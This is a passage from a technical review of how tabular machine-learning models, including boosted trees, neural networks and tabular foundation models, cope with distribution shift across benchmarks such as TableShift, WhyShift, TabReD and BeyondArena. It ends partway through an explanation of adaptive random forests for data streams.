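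Much of CatBoost's lead over XGBoost comes from HELOC, where CatBoost was right for 58.2% of the held-out applicants and XGBoost for 43.1%. Without that task, the lead shrinks from 3.0 to about 1.3 points. CatBoost's lead on College Scorecard is more reliable. In three runs with different random seeds, CatBoost scored 87.9% to 88.5% and XGBoost 83.0% to 84.5%. On hypertension, LightGBM was the best model in each of three runs, about 3 points ahead of CatBoost.

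The robust methods include group DRO, which trains for the group the model predicts worst, and CORAL, which pushes a network to represent the training populations in similar ways. Gardner and colleagues conclude that such methods narrow the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by lowering ID accuracy rather than raising OOD accuracy. However, the averages behind this conclusion do not all cover the same tasks. Ten tasks have several training populations, which most of these methods need. ASSISTments is one of them, but group DRO, CORAL and similar methods could not run on it because it has too many schools (700). XGBoost's average therefore includes its drop of more than 30 points on ASSISTments, while group DRO's average omits that task.

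The following table shows the published averages beside averages over the nine tasks that all these methods completed, calculated from the published results for each task. Each cell gives ID accuracy, OOD accuracy and the gap between them.

| Method | Published average | Average over the nine shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.862 / 0.794 / 0.068 | 0.853 / 0.818 / 0.035 |
| XGBoost | 0.857 / 0.783 / 0.074 | 0.849 / 0.805 / 0.045 |
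| LightGBM | 0.856 / 0.781 / 0.075 | 0.847 / 0.803 / 0.044 |
| Plain neural network | 0.845 / 0.774 / 0.071 | 0.835 / 0.795 / 0.040 |
| Group DRO | 0.832 / 0.791 / 0.041 | 0.832 / 0.791 / 0.041 |
| CORAL | 0.824 / 0.777 / 0.047 | 0.824 / 0.777 / 0.047 |

On the same tasks, group DRO, a robust training method, had about the same accuracy gap between populations as the plain network it builds on and was slightly less accurate. CatBoost was more accurate on both populations and had a smaller gap. Gardner and colleagues also tried group DRO with three stronger networks on five tasks and found little or no evidence that it helped.

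Wang and colleagues found the same result in a larger comparison. The 2025 revision of their study tested 45 methods in 90,000 configurations, and the robust methods did no better than ordinary training. The underlying model, such as LightGBM, and how its settings were chosen mattered more than how the robust method defined the shifts it should withstand.

More recent results for robust training on a foundation model are more favourable. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts TabPFN to improve its scores on the groups where it does worst, and compares average and worst-group scores within and between three US states. Without the adaptation, TabPFN scored 78.2 on average and 64.2 on the worst group when transferred from one state to another. Two versions of the adaptation raised the worst-group score to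 68.3 and 76.9, and neither lowered the average. However, the first version reduced the worst-group score within Massachusetts from 77.0 to 70.9. Three states are a small sample, but the results suggest that the failures on TableShift may not extend to every model and every robust training method.

### Concept shift as the rival explanation

For Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark is called WhyShift, the main cause of lost accuracy in tables is concept shift. They measured its share with DISDE, a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) that compares the old and new populations through a third, shared one. Each kind of row has a weight in the shared population proportional to

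p · q / (p + q)

where p and q are its frequencies in the old and new data. A kind of row that is rare in either population therefore counts for little. In practice, Liu and colleagues estimate these weights by training a classifier to tell old rows from new ones.

Suppose the lender's mix of groups A and B moves from 80/20 to 20/80, and B's default rate falls from 60% to 40%. The shared population is then half A and half B. The frozen model predicts "repays" for A and "defaults" for B, and its accuracy changes in steps:

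1. In the old population, it is 0.84.
2. In the shared population with the old default rates, it is 0.75.
3. In the shared population with the new default rates, it is 0.65.
4. In the new population, it is 0.50.

Only the default rates change between steps 2 and 3, so concept shift causes the 0.10 lost there, or 29% of the total loss of 0.34. Covariate shift causes the other 0.24.

Liu and colleagues applied this decomposition to XGBoost's losses in seven settings. They also trained 200 configurations of each of 22 methods, and used R² to measure how well a straight line predicts a configuration's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data.

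| Prediction | Move | Loss (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
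| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last setting artificially. They resampled Californians by age to obtain a nearly pure covariate shift, because such shifts were rare in their natural data.

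Tree ensembles, here including random forests, were competitive on the new data in six of the seven settings. But they lost about as much accuracy as other methods did, so their advantage seems to come from fitting the original data better. This agrees with TableShift's results for boosted trees.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree about the cause

TableShift's main evidence is that the performance gap grows with the change in label frequency. This pattern doesn't show whether covariate shift or concept shift causes the gap, because both can change label frequencies, as they did with the lender's default rate.

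Gardner and colleagues tried to measure concept shift directly and found that it was not clearly related to the gap. But their measure compares a neural network's internal activations on the two sets of rows and uses no labels from the new population, so it cannot detect a change in how labels depend on features. It also has a correlation of 0.99 with their measure of covariate shift. The two intensive-care tasks probably produce most of that correlation, since both measures reach tens of billions there and no more than about 13 million on any other task. Gardner and colleagues suggest that covariate shift drives the part of the gap that label frequencies don't explain. They present this as exploratory, and their concept-shift measure gives it little support.

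The benchmarks also differ in their populations. TableShift's income model trains on nine census regions, including Puerto Rico, and loses 1.3 points in New England. The WhyShift model trains only on California and loses 10.3 points in Puerto Rico. A pooled training set is more likely to contain a region similar to the new one. Several TableShift tasks also divide people by personal characteristics such as race, disability or weight. Liu and colleagues split five widely used datasets by sex and race, and found that a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained on the smallest group itself. This means there was little concept shift between the two groups.

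WhyShift found that concept shift was the main cause of the accuracy loss in most cases, but this finding covers only pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, and all its data are about the economy or traffic. It is strong evidence that concept shift matters when a model moves from one place to another. It is much weaker evidence about other shifts, such as those between patients in different wards, and TableShift's measurements do not show whether concept shift is the main cause there either.

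### Does the best model at home stay the best elsewhere?

Gardner and colleagues found that ID and OOD accuracy rise together across all tasks and methods (correlation 0.81), and concluded that improving a model on familiar data is likely to improve it on new data. Researchers had found the same pattern for images and question answering. Liu and colleagues found that it broke down under concept shift. In the table above, the line fits well only in the two settings where covariate shift dominates. Among the other five, a larger share of concept shift does not go with a worse fit, and the accident data had the lowest share and by far the worst fit.

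The two studies measure different things. A correlation across 15 tasks mostly reflects how hard each task is. Unemployment is easy to predict in both populations, with accuracies around 97% and 96%, while hospital readmission is hard in both. A lender choosing between XGBoost and CatBoost needs to know whether the ranking holds within one task, which is what WhyShift measured. Results within individual TableShift tasks are mixed. On College Scorecard, CatBoost was best on both populations. On HELOC, a network called ResNet had the highest ID accuracy but was right for only 43.1% of the held-out applicants, 15 percentage points behind CatBoost.

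Better information about the new population helped more reliably than a different algorithm. Liu and colleagues suspected that language skills affect income differently in California and Puerto Rico, so they added a column for English proficiency from the census records. XGBoost then lost 2.1 points instead of 10.3. The same column made no significant difference for the move from California to South Dakota, so choosing what to add requires some idea of how the two places differ.

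They also developed a way to find where the rule has changed. It fits one model to each population, using the weights described above, then trains a shallow decision tree to find the rows on which the two models disagree most. For California and Puerto Rico, these were mostly college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education. Five types of model, including random forests, XGBoost and LightGBM, did better with 250 labelled rows from that group added to the training data than with 250 drawn at random from Puerto Rico.

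### Features from a language model

Collecting a missing column is slow, and a language model may already contain some of the missing knowledge. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote each census row as text, with one short sentence per column. They used a language model to convert the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, and trained a small neural network on it. They hoped the relationship between the embedding and the label would change less between places.

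The test covered 7,650 transfers from one US state to another across three census tasks, with 20,000 training rows per transfer. The score was macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores. A class's F1 is high only when the model finds most of the class's members and is usually right when it predicts that class.

Without any training on the new state, the network on embeddings was the best method in 85% of transfers between states for income, 78% for moving house and 45% for public health insurance, counting only transfers where the best method led by more than one point. On the 500 transfers with the strongest concept shift in each task, embeddings improved the same small network by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for moving house, enough to beat XGBoost, but made it worse for health insurance.

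Fine-tuning the network on 32 labelled rows from the new state helped most on the 500 most shifted moves, where it raised the health-insurance score by 5.4 points, to 2.2 points above XGBoost. Over all 2,550 moves, it raised that score by only 1.2 points on average. A description of the state's economy from Wikipedia helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

The comparison with XGBoost is not quite even. Every method used 32 labelled rows from the new state to choose its settings, which Zeng and colleagues call "near-oracle", but only the fine-tuned networks trained on 32 more. XGBoost had neither these extra rows nor the embeddings, which Zeng and colleagues judged too slow for boosted trees. They also checked whether the gain came only from having more labels, using the network on embeddings. On two tasks, using 32 rows for fine-tuning and 32 for choosing settings worked better than using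 all 64 for choosing settings, and on income the two worked about equally well. The results show that a few dozen labelled outcomes from a new population are valuable, but the experiments did not test how much a boosted ensemble would gain from training on the same rows.

### Nine tabular foundation models

The first TableShift study predates most tabular foundation models. In July 2026, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine of these models on three TableShift tasks (HELOC, Childhood Lead and Voting) in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*. The nine were four versions of TabPFN (2, 2.5, 2.6 and 3), two versions of TabICL, and Mitra, LimiX and TabFM. Each model read the training rows with its default settings and predicted labels for rows from both populations. They repeated this with five random seeds and reported ROC AUC, which measures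 how well a model ranks cases even when its accuracy only matches that of a constant guess.

Every model's reported ROC AUC was lower on the held-out population, by 0.003 to 0.060. The losses were largest on Childhood Lead, smaller on HELOC and smallest on Voting. The TabPFN models generally had the highest scores on both populations, and Mitra had the largest losses on HELOC and Childhood Lead.

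Loza and colleagues call label shift the most relevant type of shift for foundation models and give HELOC as their example, but the models lost more on Childhood Lead, where the populations differ in poverty. Label shift in the strict sense leaves ROC AUC unchanged, so the loss on HELOC must have another source. HELOC divides applicants by a risk score, so its two populations differ in far more than how often people pay late.

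They also report that all models degrade, yet they describe some negative gaps, where a model did better on the held-out population. They conclude that pretraining on real tables gives higher scores but no extra robustness, and they place TabFM and the TabPFN models in the "real" group. But they describe TabFM as learning from hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets, and they mention no real pretraining tables for the later TabPFN versions. The "mixed" group contains only Mitra. These groups are too unreliable to show whether the choice of pretraining data matters.

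The small gaps are also hard to distinguish from chance. HELOC has 278 ID test rows, about 71 of them positive, so an AUC of 0.72 has a margin of error of about 0.07. Childhood Lead has 1,476 ID test rows but only about 43 positive cases, so an AUC near 0.8 would have a margin of about 0.08. Both margins exceed the largest reported gap. Running the models with five seeds does not reduce this uncertainty, because the test rows stay the same. The nine models also share those test rows, so their agreement does not amount to nine independent confirmations of a loss.

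Size limits also affected the comparison. TabFM and LimiX were too demanding to run on Voting, which has 380 features. Mitra accepts at most 10,000 training rows, so it cannot have used all the rows of Childhood Lead or Voting, which may have contributed to its poor results. This version of Voting has 37,548 training rows, about nine times as many as the TableShift version, so scores on the two are not comparable.

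Loza and colleagues conclude that the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance extends to foundation models. Over the three tasks together, models that scored higher on the training population tended to score higher on the shifted one. Within HELOC, however, the two TabICL models had middling scores on the training population but the best scores on the held-out applicants. The ranking on the training population may be mostly noise, since it rests on only 278 test rows.

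The study contains no boosted trees, so it does not show whether foundation models lose more or less performance than CatBoost does. Gardner and colleagues report accuracy, and on Childhood Lead every method was only as accurate as always predicting the same class, so their results do not answer the question either.

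## Benchmarks that train on the past and test on the future

TableShift tests a model on a population chosen in advance, such as a region or a group of schools. A lender that keeps using its model applies it to next year's applicants instead. A temporal split imitates this situation by training on the rows from before a chosen date and testing on the rows from after it. Moving the date back gives another test from the same data.

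### What a random split leaks

A random split shuffles the rows before setting some aside for testing, so the training and test rows come from the same months. Suppose group A's default rate is 10% for three years and 70% in the fourth, with equally many loans each year, and the table has a column for the year. With a random split, most of the fourth-year loans end up in the training set. The model learns to predict default for that year, and its accuracy is 0.90 on the first three years and 0.70 on the fourth, or 0.85 overall. With a temporal split at the start of the fourth year, the model trains only on years in which most of group A repaid. It therefore predicts repayment, and its accuracy on the fourth year is 0.30, which is what the lender would have experienced. Even without a year column, a random split can leak this information, because any column that changes over time, such as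 an interest rate, can reveal the period.

*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and found leaks in 11 of them. One dataset records demand for shared bicycles in 2011 and 2012. With a random split, its training data include the demand shortly before and after each test row, which a forecaster would not have. Another contains the same Facebook posts at several points in time, and a model that looks up similar training rows scored extremely well because of the repetition. A further 53 datasets had no such faults but may drift over time, and few datasets have the timestamps that a temporal split needs.

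The Facebook example is a leak between related rows, and a grouped split removes it by keeping all rows about the same post, person or firm together in either the training or the test set. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces the BeyondArena benchmark, describes two kinds of task that need such a split. In the first kind, all rows in a group share a label, as when many transactions belong to one customer who either is or isn't a fraudster. A random split would let the model identify the customer and reuse the label from training. In the second, each row has its own label, and the model has to work for a hospital or country absent from its training data.

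BeyondArena measured the effect on two grouped datasets by testing six kinds of model with both types of split. On Musk, where several rows can describe different shapes of one molecule, a random split made the task trivial, and almost every model had an error of zero. It also made the task much easier on a dataset of algorithm running times. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.60 between the two rankings on Musk and 0.49 on the running times, so about 20% and 25% of the pairs of models changed order. The Musk figure partly reflects noise, since tiny differences determine the ranking when nearly all the models are perfect. Mishra's purchasing log showed the same inflation on business data.

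The right split depends on how someone will use the model. An investigator looking for fraud among last year's transactions can train on a random sample of them and predict the rest, because both come from the same pool. A bank that wants to stop fraud as it happens needs a temporal split. Benchmarks can therefore split the same data differently. TabReD splits quotes from the insurer Homesite by date, while BeyondArena splits them at random.

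### Boosted trees and neural networks on future data

TabReD has eight datasets with between 98 and 1,026 columns. Four come from Kaggle contests on Moscow house prices, insurance sales, shopping offers and loan defaults. The other four come from a large technology company's production systems and cover restaurant cooking times, grocery deliveries, driving times and temperature. Rubachev and colleagues trained on the oldest rows, used later ones as validation data to choose settings, and tested on the latest. They tuned almost every method and repeated each final run with 15 random seeds.

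The table gives results on four of the datasets and the average rank over all eight. Methods whose scores differ by less than the variation between seeds share a rank, so many ranks are low. Higher is better in the two left columns, and lower is better in the two error columns.

| Method | Shopping offers, ROC AUC | Loan default, ROC AUC | House prices, error | Temperature, error | Average rank |
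|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.5763 | 0.8670 | 0.2419 | 1.4671 | 2.9 |
| LightGBM | 0.5758 | 0.8664 | 0.2468 | 1.4625 | 3.1 |
| CatBoost | 0.5596 | 0.8621 | 0.2482 | 1.4688 | 3.4 |
| Random forest | 0.5764 | 0.8269 | 0.2640 | 1.5838 | 7.8 |
| Plain neural network | 0.6015 | 0.8545 | 0.2508 | 1.5470 | 5.0 |
| Several plain networks, averaged | 0.6019 | 0.8557 | 0.2447 | 1.5186 | 4.1 |
| MLP-PLR, a plain network with an added layer that expands each number into several learned features | 0.5957 | 0.8568 | 0.2438 | 1.5177 | 3.8 |
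| Several MLP-PLR networks, averaged | 0.5981 | 0.8585 | 0.2381 | 1.4953 | 2.4 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.5775 | 0.8571 | 0.2440 | 1.5104 | 4.8 |
| TabR, a network that looks up similar training rows | 0.5943 | 0.8501 | 0.2820 | 1.4666 | 6.0 |

Boosted trees and simple networks did best. More elaborate networks, including FT-Transformer and TabR, were no better on average than MLP-PLR, although TabR and methods with longer training schedules had beaten simple networks on older benchmarks. On the shopping offers dataset, even the plain network beat every tree ensemble by about 2.5 points of ROC AUC. The random forest was far behind the boosted ensembles on most datasets, and on average only the linear model ranked below it.

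Averaging networks improved both network types on all eight datasets. The ambiguity decomposition guarantees this improvement on the five regression datasets. The gains were modest. Averaging lowered the error of MLP-PLR by 2.3% on house prices and by about 0.1% on cooking times.

These scores come only from future data, so they don't measure how much accuracy each method lost to drift. In a separate experiment, Rubachev and colleagues made three temporal splits and three random splits of the same sizes and compared four models on both. On six of the eight datasets, XGBoost's lead over the networks was smaller with temporal splits, most clearly against MLP-PLR. TabR did better with random splits, where it beat the plain network on cooking times and insurance sales and beat XGBoost on temperature.

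XGBoost had a larger shift gap than simple networks on these datasets, whereas the boosted trees in TableShift had gaps similar to or smaller than those of networks. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that boosted trees may be more sensitive to drift, or may be better at exploiting the information that a random split leaks. The second explanation would inflate XGBoost's random-split score without making it perform worse in use. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and it included no other boosted ensemble.

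Two methods for coping with drift did not help either, performing about the same as the plain network or slightly worse. The first, CORAL, which had already failed to improve accuracy on TableShift, pushed the network to represent nine successive periods in similar ways. The second refitted the network's last layer on the latest 20% of the training rows.

Rubachev and colleagues also plotted disagreement among the averaged networks over time as a rough measure of drift. On house prices and insurance sales, disagreement and errors rose together. On loan defaults, disagreement rose but errors fell as the data moved further from the training period, perhaps because later outcomes were easier to predict. A lender using disagreement as an alarm would have been warned even though its error rate was improving.

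### Which rows to hold back for tuning

After a temporal split sets the test rows apart, the researcher must still choose validation rows from the remaining data. Neural networks and boosted trees use the validation rows to decide when to stop training, and post-hoc ensembling uses them to set its weights. TabReD takes the latest of the remaining rows, which imitates the test, but *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) found that this makes deep models perform worse.

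Suppose the lender has loans from 2019 to 2023 and needs a model for 2024. Under TabReD's procedure, the lender trains the model on the 2019 to 2022 loans and uses the 2023 loans only to choose its settings. If the lender instead picks validation rows at random from all five years, the model trains on most of the 2023 loans. In both cases the test uses only 2024 loans, so the random choice gives the model no information about the future.

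Cai and Ye kept TabReD's test sets but chose the validation rows at random instead of withholding the most recent ones. This improved the results significantly, most of all for models that look up similar training rows, such as TabR. Those models had fallen behind tree ensembles and MLP-PLR under TabReD's procedure. The change moved the ranking closer to the one on data without drift, where they compete with boosted trees or beat them. Part of the gap that TabReD found between complex networks and boosted trees therefore came from withholding the most recent rows. This does not weaken the case for temporal test sets, because the test rows were later than the training rows under both procedures.

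Cai and Ye separated two causes by varying the training and validation periods one at a time:

- Training lag is the time between the last training row and the first test row. Models with a shorter lag had lower errors around the end of the training period, which is where deployment begins.
- Validation bias is a mismatch in the amount of drift. If the validation rows have drifted less from the training rows than the test rows have, the chosen model fits the old data well but generalises poorly.

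Whether the validation period came before or after the training period made little difference, so a lender could validate on old loans and train on recent ones. Cai and Ye used these findings to build a procedure that performed about as well as validating on random rows and gave more stable results. Giving the networks the date as a set of learned waves and trends improved them further. The experiments on the two causes used three deep models, so they do not show how much boosted trees would gain.

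BeyondArena seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares random validation rows with validation rows split by time or group, and finds that the random rows give worse results. Linear models and LightGBM performed significantly worse with random rows, while extremely randomised trees (a forest that chooses its cut points partly at random) were almost unaffected.

The two findings are compatible because BeyondArena still trains on the latest rows. It divides the training period into eight consecutive intervals, trains one model on each set of seven, validates it on the remaining one and averages the eight models. Seven of the eight models therefore learn from the most recent interval, and every validation set still comes from a different period than its training rows. The BeyondArena test also mixes grouped with temporal data, covers three kinds of model and uses one test split per dataset.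 Both studies support validating on a separate period when stacking models or weighting a library of them, provided that the final ensemble also learns from the latest rows.

### Foundation models on later, grouped and large data

BeyondArena covers far more datasets than TabReD. It selected 142 from 1,128 candidates. Of the 142, 103 use random splits, 21 use temporal splits and 18 use grouped splits. The two benchmarks are not independent, because the temporal datasets include seven of TabReD's eight. Training sets range from about 100 rows to a million. BeyondArena scores models by ROC AUC on binary classification, log-loss (which penalises poorly calibrated probabilities) on multiclass classification, and root-mean-square error on regression.

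The benchmark compares eight conventional models with three tabular foundation models: TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT. Each conventional model runs with default settings, with the best of 25 random settings, and as a post-hoc ensemble of its tuned versions. Each ensemble contains only one kind of model, so none mixes trees with networks. The foundation models use all the training rows and are not tuned.

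The table gives Elo ratings, which summarise how often one method beats another. The benchmark fixes XGBoost with default settings at 1,000. A 75-point lead corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons.

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a carefully designed plain network | 1056 | 1202 | 1283 |
| TabM, a network that imitates an ensemble of networks | 1111 | 1169 | 1212 |
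| CatBoost | 1139 | 1189 | 1208 |
| LightGBM | 991 | 1149 | 1188 |
| XGBoost | 1000 | 1112 | 1138 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 863 | 970 | 1008 |
| Random forest | 875 | 945 | 962 |
| Linear model | 792 | 854 | 889 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1224 | – | – |
| TabICLv2 | 1205 | – | – |
| TabDPT | 1052 | – | – |

Post-hoc ensembling raised every conventional model's rating, with gains ranging from 17 points for the random forest to 81 for RealMLP. However, 103 of the 142 datasets have random splits, so this is mostly evidence about data without drift. As on TabReD, the random forest rated well below the boosted ensembles, and even the tuned and ensembled forest rated below XGBoost with default settings.

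TabPFN-2.6 came second even though it did not run on training sets above 100,000 rows, where the team gave it the score of a default random forest. They treated TabDPT the same way. On half of the datasets, foundation models were significantly better than every other model, and on another 20% at least one of them matched the best conventional model. On the remaining 42 datasets, the foundation models clearly lost.

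Most of the losses occurred on particular kinds of data. Temporal datasets seemed to be one of those kinds when considered alone, and the tuned and ensembled RealMLP ranked first on them. But temporal datasets also tend to be large. Twelve of the 21 have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 10 of the other 121. To separate the effect of being temporal from the effect of size, the team fitted a regression that predicts the rank of the best foundation model on each dataset, out of 28 entries, from the dataset's properties. In the table, a positive number means a worse rank for the foundation model.

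| Property of the dataset | Change in rank, property taken alone | Change in rank, other properties held fixed | 95% interval for the adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 training rows | 9.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 |
| Grouped split | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.2 to 8.7 |
| Temporal split | 3.8 | 0.2 | −2.8 to 3.1 |
| Categorical column with over 50 values | 4.2 | 1.9 | −1.0 to 4.7 |
| More than 100 columns | 2.4 | −0.6 | −2.3 to 1.1 |

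The effect of time disappears because the temporal datasets are more often large. About 57% of them are large, against 8% of the others. If a foundation model ranks 8 places worse on large datasets, this 49-point difference alone would make it rank about 3.9 places worse on the temporal datasets. The observed difference in rank was 3.8 places.

This is evidence that a temporal split does not put foundation models at a special disadvantage. However, only nine temporal datasets have 100,000 training rows or fewer, and the interval is consistent with a loss of up to three ranks. The result also covers only the models' relative standing. BeyondArena has no in-distribution scores to compare with the temporal ones, so drift may have reduced all the models' accuracy by similar amounts. The regression also uses whichever foundation model turned out best on each dataset, whereas a user would have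 to choose one in advance.

Dataset size has the clearest effect. Each method received a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) on every dataset. Foundation models averaged between 0.14 and 0.21 on the three smaller size classes and 0.53 above 100,000 rows. TabICLv2 and the newer TabPFN-3 also fell far behind on large tables, even though both can process them. The three smaller classes did not differ significantly in a test for trends in size.

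The weakness on grouped data is real, and was still 5.6 ranks when the team left out every large dataset. It is harder to interpret, though, because there are only 18 grouped datasets and only 5% of the pairs of methods differed significantly on them. RealMLP ranked first, but the order of the rest is uncertain.

How the benchmark prepares grouped data also affects the results. For tasks with one label per row, it deletes the column that identifies the group so that models can't rely on it. For tasks with one label per group, it replaces that column with up to 50 summary statistics of the group's rows. Both steps helped on average, but TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better without them, and the team acknowledges that its setup is biased against that model. On tasks with one label per row, model rankings with and without the deletion agreed only weakly (τ = 0.43). Some of the foundation models'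 poorer performance on grouped data may therefore come from the preparation rather than from unfamiliar groups.

Several members of the BeyondArena team have a stake in the outcome. Two helped develop TabPFN-2.6 and TabPFN-3, two helped develop TabICLv2, and one of the TabICLv2 developers also helped develop RealMLP. Four are affiliated with Prior Labs, a company that builds tabular foundation models. The finding that these models lose on large and grouped data is more credible because it goes against those members' interest. Replication by an unconnected group would be more useful for the finding that drift over time is not a special weakness of these models, because that result favors them. The datasets and code are public.

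### A foundation model pretrained on drifting data

The synthetic tables used to pretrain TabPFN normally contain no shift. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, changed them so that the rules drift. They generate each table as follows:

1. Draw a random causal graph, in which each node is a weighted sum of its parents, plus noise, passed through a simple function. Some nodes become the features and one becomes the label.
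2. Pick a small share of the causal links to drift.
3. Draw a second random graph that takes the time as its input and returns the change in the weight of each drifting link.
4. Generate rows for a series of periods, each with its own weights, and mark every row with its period.

The network trained on about 30.7 million tables. In each one, it received the labeled rows from early periods and learned to predict the labels of rows from later periods. The positions of the features, the label and the drifting links are random, so the tables contain covariate shift, label shift, concept shift and mixtures of them.

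A network trained on millions of drifting tables is meant to extrapolate trends. Suppose group A's default rate rises from 10% to 13%, 16% and 19% over four years. A model without dates, trained on the same number of loans from each year, would predict 14.5% for the fifth. A boosted tree ensemble with a column for the year could at best predict 19%, the fourth year's rate, because its predictions are constant beyond its last split. The network can continue the trend to 22%. If the rise stops, it will overshoot, as would any model that extends the trend.

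Helli and colleagues tested the model on 18 small classification datasets, 8 synthetic and 10 real, and used 12 others to choose its settings. They compared it with XGBoost, CatBoost, LightGBM, standard TabPFN and two ways of training a neural network. The tree ensembles and standard TabPFN each received the data in three forms: all training periods with dates, all training periods without dates, and only the latest training period. Each tuned baseline had 1,200 seconds to search for settings.

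The table shows scores on the later periods, averaged over the datasets. The second row shows the best baseline result for each score separately. Expected calibration error is the average distance between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, real | ROC AUC, synthetic | ROC AUC, real | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, real |
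|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.754 | 0.736 | 0.844 | 0.822 | 0.126 | 0.062 |
| Best baseline | 0.665 | 0.712 | 0.749 | 0.820 | 0.164 | 0.083 |

On the synthetic data, the model led by 9 points of accuracy. These datasets contain stronger and cleaner drift than the real ones and more closely resemble the model's pretraining data. On the real data, the model ranked cases about as well as the best baseline, with a lead in ROC AUC of 0.002, well within the 0.01 margin of error. It was still 2.4 points more accurate, and its probabilities were better calibrated. The best baseline was standard TabPFN, and CatBoost reached at most 0.796 in ROC AUC, so most of the advantage over boosted trees came from the foundation model itself.

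On real test rows from the training periods, the model did slightly worse than standard TabPFN, with a ROC AUC of 0.887 against 0.894 at best. Helli and colleagues expected this, since they had optimised for later periods. Their model also has the early TabPFN's size limit, so they had to subsample some of the real datasets.

Nguyen and colleagues later tested Drift-Resilient TabPFN on 14 other datasets as part of their work on detecting harmful shift. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points, which was true of seven datasets. With the model, accuracy on the shifted data was on average 1.4 points lower across all 14 datasets and 2.2 points lower on the seven harmful ones, and all seven shifts remained harmful. The model was measurably worse on three image datasets.

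The re-test is hard for a model that learned about drift over time, because the seven harmful datasets involve changes of place, group or style, with no sequence of earlier periods from which to infer a trend. Five of them consist of images or texts that another network had converted into columns of numbers. The other two are a heart-disease dataset and a forest dataset in which the test rows come from different elevations. The results are good evidence that pretraining on drifting tables gives no general protection against shift, but they provide little evidence about tables like the lender's, where the rows are dated and the rules change from year to year.

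## Ensembles that keep learning on data streams

Adaptive ensembles deal with concept shift by changing their members as new labels arrive, because averaging cannot correct a rule that all the members learned from old labels. Researchers developed most of these ensembles for data streams, which are often too large to store, so the model usually learns from each labelled row once and then discards it. The model must also be ready to predict at any moment.

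Gomes, Bifet and colleagues (2017) adapted the random forest to data streams in *Adaptive random forests for evolving data stream classification*. Their Adaptive Random Forest (ARF) monitors each tree separately and replaces a tree when its errors rise. ARF has become a standard baseline in research on streams.

### How a tree grows from a stream

An ordinary decision tree looks at all the training rows before it chooses a split. ARF uses Hoeffding trees, which Domingos and Hulten proposed in 2000 and which decide from running counts. The tree starts as a single leaf. Each leaf counts how often every label occurs with every feature value, and after every few hundred rows it compares the two best features to split on. It splits if the best one leads the second best by more than

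ε = √(R² · ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of rows the leaf has counted, δ is the accepted risk of a wrong choice, and R is the range of the score that ranks the features. For information gain, a common score, R is 1 when there are two classes. If δ is one in ten million, the required lead ε is 0.20 after 200 rows, 0.09 after 1,000 and 0.04 after 5,000. A leaf therefore splits early when one feature is clearly better than the rest, and later when the top two score similarly. If the top two are still nearly tied when ε falls below a set limit, the leaf splits anyway.

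Bagging samples from the full training set, which is impossible when the set keeps growing. ARF imitates it by drawing a random number for each tree whenever a row arrives, and the tree counts the row that many times. Draws from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 would reproduce ordinary bagging, in which a tree skips about 37% of the rows. ARF uses a mean of 6, so a tree skips about 0.25% of the rows and counts most rows between three and nine times. The larger counts make the trees split sooner and grow deeper. They also weaken the guarantee behind the formula, because copies of a row are not independent observations. The forest relies on averaging to limit the resulting overfitting.

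As in an ordinary random forest, each new node in an adaptive random forest considers only a random subset of the features. The commands on the *adaptive random forest* page for MOA, a widely used stream-learning package, set the subset size to the square root of the number of features, plus one. With 25 features, each node chooses among six.

### How the forest replaces a tree

Each tree has two drift detectors that follow its errors. ARF can use any detector, and a common choice is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007. ADWIN keeps a list of the tree's recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. As results come in, it divides the list into an older and a newer part at many different points. It reports a change if the error rates of any two parts differ by more than

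ε = √(ln(4W/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

W is the length of the list, and n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts. ADWIN then drops the older part, so the list grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a drift. A smaller δ demands stronger evidence. ARF gives one detector a larger δ for warnings and the other a smaller δ for drifts:

1. At a warning, the forest starts a background tree, which learns from every new row but does not vote.
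2. At a drift, the background tree takes the old tree's place. If the warning never turns into a drift, the old tree stays.
3. Each tree's vote counts in proportion to the share of rows it has predicted correctly since it joined the forest.

Suppose the lender's forest has three trees that all predict "repays" for group A and "defaults" for group B, and each was right on 840 of its last 1,000 applicants. Group A's default rate then jumps from 10% to 70%, raising each tree's error rate from 16% to 64%. Suppose also that errors occur at exactly these rates, and that δ is 0.01 for warnings and 0.001 for drifts.

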